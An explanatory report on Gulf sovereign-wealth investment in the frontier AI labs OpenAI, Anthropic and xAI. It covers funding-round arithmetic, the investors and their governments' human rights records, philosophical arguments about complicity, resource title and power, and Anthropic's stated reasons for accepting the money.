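# Should frontier AI labs take money from authoritarian governments?

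## Which governments have invested in which AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The frontier labs OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok) have all sold shares to investment funds of Gulf monarchies. xAI is Elon Musk's company, which merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), by June 2026 the United Arab Emirates had a stake in all three labs, Qatar had stakes in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia had a stake in xAI.

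Critics of these investments think a company that expects its product to transform economies and armies should not use it to enrich unelected rulers or give them a reason to expect favours. Some defenders answer that the labs need enormous sums, and that a small shareholder with no say in the company is harmless. Others go further and want the Gulf states as full partners in building AI. According to Semafor, Anthropic first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then took it.

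### Why the labs raise outside money

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the lab has to pay for them before the model earns anything. Answering customers' questions afterwards takes more chips. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It shows that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

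For most of its history, Anthropic spent far more than it earned. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024, and revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. That means the company spent about $2.75 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. OpenAI's ratio was similar. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI has not filed those figures with the regulator, so they are a little less reliable than Anthropic's.

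By the first half of 2026 Anthropic was close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion. Its remaining bills are mostly for the future, because labs order computing capacity years before they use it. Anthropic has signed long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion and must pay about half of that by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

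Google and Meta also train large models, and their chips are no cheaper, but both had very profitable advertising businesses before they trained any large language models, and they can use those profits to pay for new ones. A lab without such a parent has to borrow, sell shares, or make a deal with a supplier. Supplier deals come with obligations. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, whether or not it uses them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

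That leaves selling shares to investors who don't sell chips. Few can put a billion dollars or more into a single private company. Those few include sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Several of the largest belong to Gulf states with oil and gas income to invest.

### How a funding round works

A private company raises money in rounds, which it usually labels with letters (Series F, Series G and so on). In each round it creates new shares and sells them at an agreed price. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. It also equals what the investors agreed the company was worth before the round plus the cash they put in.

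Anthropic's round of February 2026 makes a convenient example. The company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, a figure that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) describes as "including the money raised", in other words post-money. The new investors' share is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation:

$30 billion ÷ $380 billion = 7.9%

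If Anthropic had 3.5 billion shares before the round, each worth $100, they would be worth $350 billion in total. (The real share count was different, but the percentages are the same.) To raise $30 billion, the company would issue 300 million new shares, which would be 7.9% of the new total of 3.8 billion.

The round dilutes the old shareholders, meaning they now own a smaller fraction of the company. Someone who held 10% before the round holds 9.2% after it, but the stake is still worth about $35 billion, because the company's value rose from $350 billion to $380 billion. Each later round shrinks the fraction again. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, and by the same simple arithmetic the February group's 7.9% fell to about 7.4%, unless its members bought more. This is one reason funds invest in round after round.

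The 7.9% stake belongs to the whole group of investors in the February round, not just the one named in a headline. Anthropic (2026) named more than 35 of them, and each billion dollars invested bought roughly a quarter of one per cent of the company.

The lead investor negotiates the price and terms with the company and normally commits one of the larger sums. Other investors then join on those terms. In very large rounds, several firms share the lead role, and a second tier of firms are called co-leads. These titles are some indication of the size of a firm's commitment and its standing with the company, but they don't by themselves give it a board seat or a vote.

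All of this concerns new shares, where the money goes to the company. Investors can also buy existing shares from current shareholders, who then receive the money. This is called a secondary sale. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 included both kinds. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company sold 956.4 million new shares and its seven co-founders sold 23.6 million of their own, all at $83 each. About $79 billion went to the company, before fees, and about $2 billion went to the founders.

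Whether a state fund buys new or existing shares in a lab matters for the ethics. When it buys new shares, the lab takes its money and uses it to pay for training. When it buys existing shares, it gets the same kind of stake but the lab may receive nothing, so an authoritarian government can part-own a lab that has never raised money from it. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, has done both with OpenAI, joining funding rounds and taking part in large secondary sales, according to Combs (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the proceeds went to FTX's estate rather than to Anthropic.

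### The investors and who controls them

MGX matters most because it is the only Gulf investor with stakes in all three labs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by Abu Dhabi's government, and G42, the emirate's AI conglomerate, founded MGX in 2024.

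Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs both G42 and MGX, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. His role as adviser is a good part of why critics single out MGX, which invests in American AI labs. Some of MGX's money may not be Abu Dhabi's own. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments from investors, but doesn't identify them.

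The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, manages more than $580 billion, according to Darasha, writing for the business news site Zawya. It answers to the Qatari state, which is ruled by an emir. QIA's investment in Anthropic in September 2025 opened the company to Middle Eastern sovereign wealth, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) calls "a source of capital it had previously ignored".

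Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the Saudi government, chairs the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). PIF backs HUMAIN, the kingdom's AI company. Unlike the other investors, HUMAIN builds data centres and sells AI services itself. Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI when the two companies already planned to develop a data centre in Saudi Arabia and deploy Grok there.

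### What counts as authoritarian

In this report, an authoritarian government is one that its people cannot remove through free elections and that restricts speech, the press and association. Most writers rely on ratings from two organisations. Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores countries on political rights and civil liberties and rates each one Free, Partly Free or Not Free. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, surveys experts on each country and classifies it as a liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy or closed autocracy. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair, while closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature.

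| Country | Freedom House, 2025 edition | V-Dem, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Not Free | Closed autocracy |
| Qatar | Not Free | Closed autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | Closed autocracy |
| Singapore | Partly Free | Electoral autocracy |

The three Gulf states are not borderline cases. Hereditary rulers govern all of them, and no election can replace those rulers.

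Singapore, whose sovereign wealth fund GIC led Anthropic's February 2026 round together with the American firm Coatue, is harder to classify. Singaporeans vote in contested elections, but the same party has won every general election since before independence, and the government tightly limits protest and the press. Whether Singapore fits the definition depends on whether its voters could really remove the government. The two ratings don't settle that, since V-Dem classifies the country as a type of autocracy while Freedom House puts it in its middle group. The table of investments below therefore includes GIC, though the dispute is mostly about the Gulf. A rule against taking money from any state that falls short of full political freedom would exclude GIC too.

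### The investments, lab by lab

Most of the entries for Anthropic come from the company's announcements of its September 2025 round and its May round (Anthropic, 2026), and from its February announcement, already mentioned. The GIC figure comes from Bloomberg, as reported in The Business Times' *‘IPO and beyond’*. "Unknown" in the table refers to the fund's share of the round, even where the total is public.

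| Lab | Date and round | State investor | Role | Size of round | Fund's own amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025, at a $300bn valuation | MGX (UAE) | Investor | Not given | Unknown | Combs |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | MGX (UAE) | Co-lead | $122bn | Unknown | Varghese |
| Anthropic | September 2025, Series F | QIA (Qatar) | Significant investor | $13bn | Unknown | Anthropic |
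| Anthropic | September 2025, Series F | GIC (Singapore) | Significant investor | $13bn | Part of $4.5bn+ over three rounds | The Business Times |
| Anthropic | February 2026, Series G | GIC (Singapore) | Lead, with Coatue | $30bn | Part of the same $4.5bn+ | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | February 2026, Series G | MGX (UAE) | Co-lead | $30bn | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | February 2026, Series G | QIA (Qatar) | Significant investor | $30bn | Unknown | Anthropic |
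| Anthropic | May 2026, Series H | GIC (Singapore) | Co-lead | $65bn | Part of the same $4.5bn+ | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | May 2026, Series H | MGX (UAE) | Significant investor | $65bn | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | May 2026, Series H | QIA (Qatar) | Participant | $65bn | Unknown | Darasha |
| Anthropic | November 2026, public offering | MGX (UAE) | Buyer | $81.3bn | Unknown | Varghese |
| xAI | January 2026, Series E | MGX (UAE) | Investor | $20bn | Unknown | Varghese |
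| xAI | January 2026, Series E | QIA (Qatar) | Investor | $20bn | Unknown | Semafor |
| xAI | February 2026 (announced) | HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | "Significant minority shareholder" | Not given | $3bn | Semafor |

MGX has invested in OpenAI more often than the table shows. By Varghese's count, the $122 billion round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment, so it has invested at least six times. In late October 2026, MGX was in talks to join OpenAI's next round, of $30 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Alpha Dhabi recycles its SpaceX and Anthropic gains* (2026).

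The entry for QIA in May 2026 is a little less certain than the others. Darasha reports that QIA took part in the $65 billion round, but Anthropic left it off the published list of significant investors, after including it in both earlier rounds. Both accounts could be right, because QIA may have invested less this time and not counted as significant.

HUMAIN's is the only Gulf investment in the table with a published amount. QIA declined to disclose how much it invested in Anthropic in September 2025, according to Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*. This gap matters because an argument about whether a lab depends on a government's money should start with how much the lab received.

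The sizes of GIC's and MGX's stakes in Anthropic can still be estimated roughly. GIC, which describes itself as one of Anthropic's largest investors, put more than $4.5 billion into the company over three rounds. At the offer price in November, its stake was worth about $15 billion, or about 1% of the company's total value of about $1.5 trillion. MGX's spokesperson reported an unrealised gain of roughly $20 billion after the first day of trading, so its stake must be worth more than that, which is at least a little over 1% of the company and could be a good deal more. For comparison, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the final prospectus, reports that Amazon held 14.6% after the offering and Google 13.4%.

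In November, Anthropic sold shares in a public offering and also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The state money went only into the public offering, where Abu Dhabi's MGX bought shares (Varghese and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*).

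It is less clear whether another Gulf fund also bought shares. Varghese mentions no other, but companies don't publish a full list of who received shares in a public offering, so a purchase by QIA could easily have gone unreported. According to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, bankers had told prospective investors that Anthropic would give priority to its existing backers, which would have put QIA in a good position if it wanted more shares.

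Anthropic's ordinary shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November, so a Gulf fund can now buy them from other shareholders without asking Anthropic. The company can still decide whom to sell new shares to, but it has much less control over who owns the existing ones. SpaceX has also gone public, and HUMAIN's stake in xAI has become SpaceX stock.

The table leaves out Gulf money that reaches the labs through other investors' funds. Alpha Wave Global, an American investment manager, was on Anthropic's list of investors for February 2026. EnterpriseAM reports that Alpha Dhabi, part of the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC, owns about 24% of one of Alpha Wave's funds, which gives it indirect holdings in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. In March another IHC company agreed to buy 50.1% of Alpha Wave itself. To refuse all Gulf money, a lab would have to ask its American investors where their money came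 from.

Mistral, the French lab, is not in the table because its known tie to MGX is a venture to build data centres in France, in which the French state investment bank Bpifrance is also a partner. Varghese doesn't list Mistral among the AI developers in which MGX owns a stake.

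## The case for refusing the money

A lab that turns down Gulf money gives up funding it wants, so it needs a better reason than distaste. Critics can offer three reasons. A lab that does business with a repressive government may share the blame for the repression (complicity). The money may belong to the country's people, in which case the rulers had no right to invest it (title). And a stake in AI may help the rulers stay in power (power). These arguments have different weaknesses, and a lab could accept one while rejecting the others. All three depend to some extent on what the governments have done.

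### The human rights record

The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* describes the UAE as a country without political parties, a free press or open elections. Dissidents face torture, and speech that causes "damage to national unity" can bring a life sentence or the death penalty. The article quotes the US State Department's human rights report for 2024, which lists credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people living abroad. The UAE is a close US partner, so the department had little reason to exaggerate.

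Ahmed Mansoor, the best-known human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, has been in prison since 2017. A court sentenced him to ten years over his online posts. In 2024 he was a defendant in a mass trial of more than 80 people, 43 of whom were sentenced to life in prison. The Emirati authorities said the defendants had set up a terrorist organisation. Amnesty International called the trial unfair.

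For an AI company the surveillance allegations are more worrying, because they concern Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok, a messaging app, to spy on the people who installed it. In 2020 Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, tied the app to Tahnoon and G42, and put Tahnoon at the centre of several hacking and spying operations. According to The Intercept, a former G42 engineer later told Wired that AI analysed all of ToTok's calls and messages for anything the government considered suspicious.

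These are still allegations from journalists and researchers, and the engineer is anonymous. A co-founder of ToTok denied in 2020 that the app was a spying tool. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and neither G42 nor MGX responded to its requests to interview Tahnoon.

In 2017 the Saudi authorities detained members of the country's elite in what they called an anti-corruption campaign. Human Rights Watch says that the campaign involved arbitrary detention, abuse and the extortion of property, and that the country's sovereign wealth fund, PIF, benefited directly. The following year Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. A US intelligence assessment published in 2021 concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The Saudi government rejected that conclusion, and the crown prince denies ordering the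 killing.

The best-documented abuses in Qatar concern migrant workers, who make up most of the population. Amnesty International and other groups have collected many cases of unpaid wages and of employers who controlled whether a worker could leave. The Qatari government points to its 2020 reforms, which introduced a minimum wage and let workers change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatar also bans political parties and punishes criticism of the emir. Still, nobody has made allegations about QIA's chairman like those about MGX's, so critics have a weaker case for singling out QIA.

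### Complicity

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong. The contribution has to help cause the wrong, or at least be capable of helping. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully a wrongdoer. Pardoning a wrong long after it happened may fall short of complicity, because the pardon has no effect on the wrong.

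*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book in which they worked this out, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily and knew what she was contributing to. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on how essential her part was, how close it came to the wrong itself and whether she could reverse it. Shared purpose is how much she wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, so both halves of the formula are zero.

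Unlike the teller, a lab that sells shares to MGX does so freely and knows who is buying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in a 2025 memo to staff that Gulf investment would benefit dictators. The lab's responsibility is therefore high, and torture is about as bad as a wrong can be. But the lab doesn't want anyone tortured, so the second half of the formula is zero and the result depends on the size of the lab's contribution.

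Critics have trouble showing that the lab is an accomplice, because the money goes from the government to the lab. An accomplice usually gives the wrongdoer something useful, but a lab that sells shares to Abu Dhabi leaves it with less cash for its police. The shares may later bring Abu Dhabi a large profit, and the association may make the government look more respectable than it is. A lab that hopes for another investment also has a reason to keep quiet about political prisoners. These contributions are real but indirect, and the Emirati state could easily pay for its prisons without them. By Lepora and Goodin's formula, the lab bears some blame, but fairly little.

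The philosopher Christopher Kutz's version of the argument applies even when a contribution is small. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of one of his lectures, he rejects most people's assumption that nobody is accountable for a harm they made no difference to, because groups do very serious harm and often every member can truthfully claim to have made no difference.

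One of Kutz's examples resembles the labs' situation quite closely. Miriam has pacifist leanings, but she works in a university lab funded by the US Defense Department, researching technology that will probably end up in weapons. She tells herself that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of a larger project, and that this project is the Defense Department's. Miriam also takes money from the party she disapproves of, and Kutz doesn't think that excuses her.

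Whether Miriam's case applies to the labs depends on what the investor is paying for. The Defense Department funds her research because it wants to use the results. If Abu Dhabi invests in Anthropic to get better AI for its security services, Anthropic's researchers are in Miriam's position. If it invests only to make money, as it might in a supermarket chain, the project it shares with the researchers is making money, and it is a stretch to say that they take part in jailing dissidents. A fund can have both motives. There is more reason to suspect this of MGX than of most funds, because its chairman is also the national security adviser.

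Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz argues that Miriam can't sustain the belief that her work is separate, but plenty of people easily deceive themselves about their jobs. Pauer-Studer would ask whether a person's description of her role is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation she is involved with. That is a better test for a company, because what Abu Dhabi set MGX up to do matters more than how Anthropic's executives feel about MGX.

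Even a lab that is complicit may be right to take the money. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be right when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. One of their cases is an aid agency that has to supply a warlord to reach people who would otherwise starve. They think the agency still does something wrong and shouldn't use its good intentions to deny it. So complicity is a reason to refuse that other reasons can outweigh. But "the only way" is a strict condition, and a lab that could have raised the same sum from someone else doesn't meet it.

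### Title

Suppose a Gulf monarchy released all its political prisoners tomorrow. It would still be investing money that, on one view, doesn't belong to it.

In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, Wenar (2008) argues that a country's natural resources belong to its people, so a dictator who sells the oil without their consent is selling stolen goods. He asks readers to imagine that President Reagan had secretly sold the oil off Louisiana and Florida to Shell, put the proceeds in his own bank account and ordered the FBI to suppress anyone who objected. Americans would have had no doubt that the oil was theirs. Wenar later developed the idea in a book, *Blood Oil*.

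Someone who buys stolen goods doesn't normally become their owner. Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, points out that international practice makes an exception when the thieves have seized a whole country. If a group overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, courts all over the world will treat the buyer as the rightful owner. Pogge calls this power to transfer ownership the international resource privilege, and his examples of sellers include the Saudis.

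Gulf sovereign wealth comes largely from oil and gas, so if Wenar is right, much of the cash a Gulf fund pays for shares is the proceeds of theft. A lab is one step further removed from the oil than Shell is. In many legal systems, someone who gives something of value for stolen cash can keep it if they accepted it in good faith, which requires not knowing it was stolen. But no lab can claim not to know where the UAE's money comes from.

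Wenar's test is whether the people consent to the sale. In a draft of the same paper, he writes that their right is violated when they "could not possibly authorize" it. People who risk prison for criticising their rulers can't authorise much, and their silence isn't agreement. The Gulf monarchies seem to fail this test clearly.

The legal basis is weaker. Wenar relies partly on the first article of the two main UN human rights covenants, which lets all peoples freely dispose of their natural wealth. He counted 151 of the UN's 192 members that had ratified at least one covenant, but Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar had ratified neither when he wrote. Qatar joined both in 2018. The UAE's constitution supports his argument better, because it makes natural resources the public property of each emirate, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as the ruling family's.

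Gulf citizens are also much better off than the people Wenar mostly has in mind. His main example is Equatorial Guinea, where oil had produced the world's fourth-highest average income while three-quarters of the people were malnourished. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, once put QIA's assets at $354 billion for 317,000 Qatari citizens. That is about $1.1 million each, four times the figure for Norway's fund, and QIA has grown a great deal since. Many Qataris may be perfectly happy with how the emir manages their gas, but giving them a good return does not make up for selling it without asking them.

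Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015), a blog on political philosophy, disputes the premise that peoples own natural resources. If someone finds gold in her back garden, why should it belong to the nation rather than to her? And if resources do belong to everyone collectively, why should they belong to one nation rather than the whole world? These are fair questions, but if either individuals or humanity own the oil, the rulers still don't.

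The biggest problem with the title argument is how much else it condemns. Wenar thinks ordinary consumers buy stolen goods every day, in their petrol, clothes and phones. By that reasoning, a lab that turned MGX away would still be dealing in stolen property if its staff flew on Gulf jet fuel. A critic can answer that a lab knows who its investors are, while a motorist doesn't know whose oil is in the tank. That makes the lab's choice more deliberate, but the argument still isn't specific to AI, since it gives as much reason to keep Gulf money out of football as out of Anthropic.

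PIF may be a simpler case. If Human Rights Watch is right, some of the assets it controls came from identifiable people who gave them up in detention in 2017. One can believe those people should get their assets back without a theory of collective ownership.

### Power

The power argument is the only one of the three that is specific to AI. Even an absolute ruler needs people to staff the police, read intercepted messages and fire on crowds, and some of those people may eventually refuse. AI could do a growing share of that work. A system that monitors every phone call in a country needs far fewer loyal officers than a traditional secret police. If the G42 engineer's account of ToTok is true, Abu Dhabi has already built an early version of such a system.

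Rulers also need revenue. Wenar explains that oil money pays for security forces and spies, and frees a ruler from having to tax his citizens, who might demand some accountability in return. A large stake in AI could serve the same purposes after the oil money runs out. It would be worth most in the future that critics fear most, in which AI does most of the work and the labour of ordinary citizens is worth very little. The ruler would then not need his people as soldiers or taxpayers.

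This worry about AI and dictatorship is serious, but it is less clear how much a minority shareholding adds to it. A passive investor doesn't receive a copy of the model. A government can often buy access to a chatbot like any other customer, or download an openly released model. The surveillance that people attribute to G42 began years before MGX owned any part of an American lab. The financial gain also looks modest, since MGX's paper profit of roughly $20 billion on Anthropic is about 1.5% of the $1.3 trillion at which AGSI valued the four largest Emirati funds some years ago.

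The argument is stronger if a small stake can lead to influence over the lab's decisions. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026), a study for the German research institute SWP, argues that the big Gulf funds serve their governments' foreign policy as well as turning oil revenue into investments. A government with political aims might buy 1% of a lab so that the lab will listen to it when choosing where to build data centres or who gets early access to a new model. Critics would need evidence that labs grant such favours to show that this is more than a suspicion. Without such evidence, the power argument is strong against deals that hand over chips, data centres or models, but weak against the sale of a few shares.

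### The Saudi refusal of 2024

Anthropic had to decide which Gulf governments it would accept as shareholders when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX had bought its Anthropic shares in 2021 for $500 million. It still held about 7.8% of the company at the time of its bankruptcy, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and its estate wanted to sell the shares to repay customers who had lost money. Judge John Dorsey approved the plan in February 2024, after FTX reached a compromise with a group of customers who had objected.

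In March, while bankers were seeking buyers, The Block (2024) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money. One of CNBC's unnamed sources said Anthropic's executives had cited national security. The same report named Abu Dhabi's Mubadala as an interested buyer.

Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* describes a court filing that lists the buyers. The largest, ATIC Third International Investment Company, is associated with Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and was to buy 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, more than half of the shares on sale. The trading firm Jane Street took nearly $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity took about $44 million. At Anthropic's most recent valuation of $18.4 billion, ATIC's purchase came to a little under 3% of the company. That stake was too small to give it control of Anthropic even with voting rights, so control was probably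 not the security concern.

It is unclear who deserves credit for the refusal or blame for the sale. FTX's estate was the seller, and the court had to approve the sale. Anthropic's founders could reject buyers but took no part in the sale process, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which also relies on CNBC. On that account, Anthropic did not choose Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, but it made known that it would reject Saudi investors and did not use its veto against Mubadala.

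Anthropic's different treatment of Saudi Arabia and the UAE suggests that it wasn't applying a rule about authoritarian governments. Freedom House and V-Dem put the two countries in the same categories, so a rule against closed autocracies would have excluded both. Anthropic hasn't published its reasons. It may have considered Saudi Arabia a greater security risk, or a greater embarrassment because of Khashoggi's murder, but this is guesswork. The 2024 reports support only a refusal of Saudi money, although Semafor later described Anthropic as having refused all Gulf money. Abu Dhabi became a shareholder about a year and a half before Anthropic sold new shares to Qatar.

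Most of the few comparable cases date from the months after Khashoggi's death. In October 2018 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suspended his role on the advisory board of Neom, Saudi Arabia's planned desert city, until the facts were known. The following year the Hollywood agency Endeavor returned PIF's $400 million investment. But OpenAI has since talked to PIF about raising money, as Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors*.

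### If one lab refuses, the fund can buy a rival

Defenders of Gulf investment often reply that refusing changes nothing, because if Anthropic turns MGX away, MGX will buy more of OpenAI or xAI. The facts partly support them. MGX already owns part of all three labs. Saudi Arabia, which Anthropic kept out in 2024, got into xAI two years later when HUMAIN invested $3 billion. Anthropic's refusal may have had nothing to do with that deal, but it didn't keep Saudi money out of frontier AI.

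Philosophers have long debated the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. George would be working on the weapons himself, against the convictions on which he has built his life.

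This may not help a lab much, because Williams was concerned with integrity, and a company has no life or convictions apart from those of the people who run it. Defenders of taking the money can also appeal to the enthusiastic rival. A lab that considers its competitors reckless will say that refusing Gulf money does harm, because the money will go to them instead.

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, contains a well-known counterexample to the excuse in its title. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later they grow uneasy about this, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover's lesson is that a tiny share of a large harm still counts.

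The bean example rebuts a lab's claim that its own contribution is too small to matter, but not the claim that a rival would replace it. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred more beans, but if one lab refuses and the fund invests the same money in another for the same return, the refusal doesn't reduce the harm.

The power argument is about consequences, so the replaceability reply can succeed against it, but only if the fund would do equally well elsewhere. That is doubtful, because Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in November, and few investments of that size did similarly well. A fund that couldn't buy new Anthropic shares would have had to take its next-best option or pay existing shareholders enough to sell theirs. Refusal would have cost the fund something, though probably much less than $20 billion.

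The objection that a ruler could simply invest elsewhere weakens the complicity argument but doesn't defeat it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes an account in which a contribution can count even if the wrong could have happened without it. One example is a back-up assassin, who matters because the first one might miss. Similarly, a lab that is one of several possible investments for a ruler carries some blame, though less than an irreplaceable partner would. Kutz concedes even less to the objection, since he designed his principle for people who make no difference to the outcome.

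The reply that another lab would take the money doesn't answer the argument that the government has no rightful title to it, just as a shopkeeper who buys a stolen bicycle isn't excused because the shop next door would have bought it.

The argument that a rival would take the money also fails when every lab relies on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can each say that MGX would only invest in one of the others. Each may be right, but if all three refused together, the fund would have far fewer places to invest. Such an agreement would have been more effective a few years ago, when all the labs were private and could choose most of their shareholders. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX are listed, an agreement could cover only their new shares, and it would take a law to keep Gulf funds from buying the rest.

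## Amodei's case for taking the money with limits

Dario Amodei had wanted the whole industry to stay out of the Gulf, at least as a place to build data centres. In a long Slack message to staff in July 2025, he said this effort had failed and explained why Anthropic would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Kylie Robison obtained the message and reported it in WIRED. In it, Amodei was franker about the downsides than companies usually are in public.

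### The argument step by step

WIRED published extracts from the message, so any reconstruction involves some guesswork about how the parts fit together. The argument seems to run like this:

1. The Gulf states have a very large amount of capital to invest.
2. Without that capital, Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.
3. The world is better off if Anthropic stays at the frontier.
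4. Anthropic tried to keep the industry from building in the Gulf and failed, and its rivals now get both money and data centres there.
5. It is dangerous to hand an authoritarian government the AI supply chain, and much less dangerous to sell it a passive investment.
6. The fact that bad people will profit is not enough reason to refuse.
7. Anthropic can take the money and refuse any conditions that come with it.

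So Anthropic should take the money and nothing else.

Amodei's case is mostly empirical. In the message, quoted in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025), he put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more". That is more than twenty times Anthropic's revenue for 2025, but it was an estimate of what the whole region could invest, and nobody had offered Anthropic anything like it. He said that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without the money, which is a weaker claim than saying that Anthropic would fall behind.

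Amodei's argument depends on the premise that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, though none of the published extracts states it. Without that premise, the argument shows only that the money would be good for Anthropic. The company has long held that a lab concerned about safety has to be among the leaders so that it can study the strongest models and influence its rivals and lawmakers. This is partly a moral claim and partly a prediction that Anthropic will behave better than whichever lab would take its place. OpenAI and xAI could make the same claim about themselves, and probably believe it. However much money the Gulf has, someone who thinks Anthropic mostly speeds up a dangerous race has no reason to accept Amodei's conclusion.

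The record supports Amodei's account of the failed campaign fairly well. Anthropic backed a Biden administration rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including the Gulf states, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. Anthropic's stance annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Combs, and an Nvidia representative accused American firms of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling. Also that May, Trump toured the Gulf with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Kurko notes that Anthropic was absent. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN announced that it was buying 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and OpenAI joined G42's plans for a data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi.

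But Anthropic had campaigned against chips and data centres in the Gulf, so losing that campaign doesn't by itself justify taking Gulf money. Amodei connected the two through competition. He thought rivals were gaining a large advantage from their Gulf deals, and he wanted to "make up some of that disadvantage while remaining less objectionable". His claim about bad people profiting is the only purely moral premise, and facts about the size of Gulf funds or the conduct of rivals couldn't establish it.

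### Capital and the supply chain

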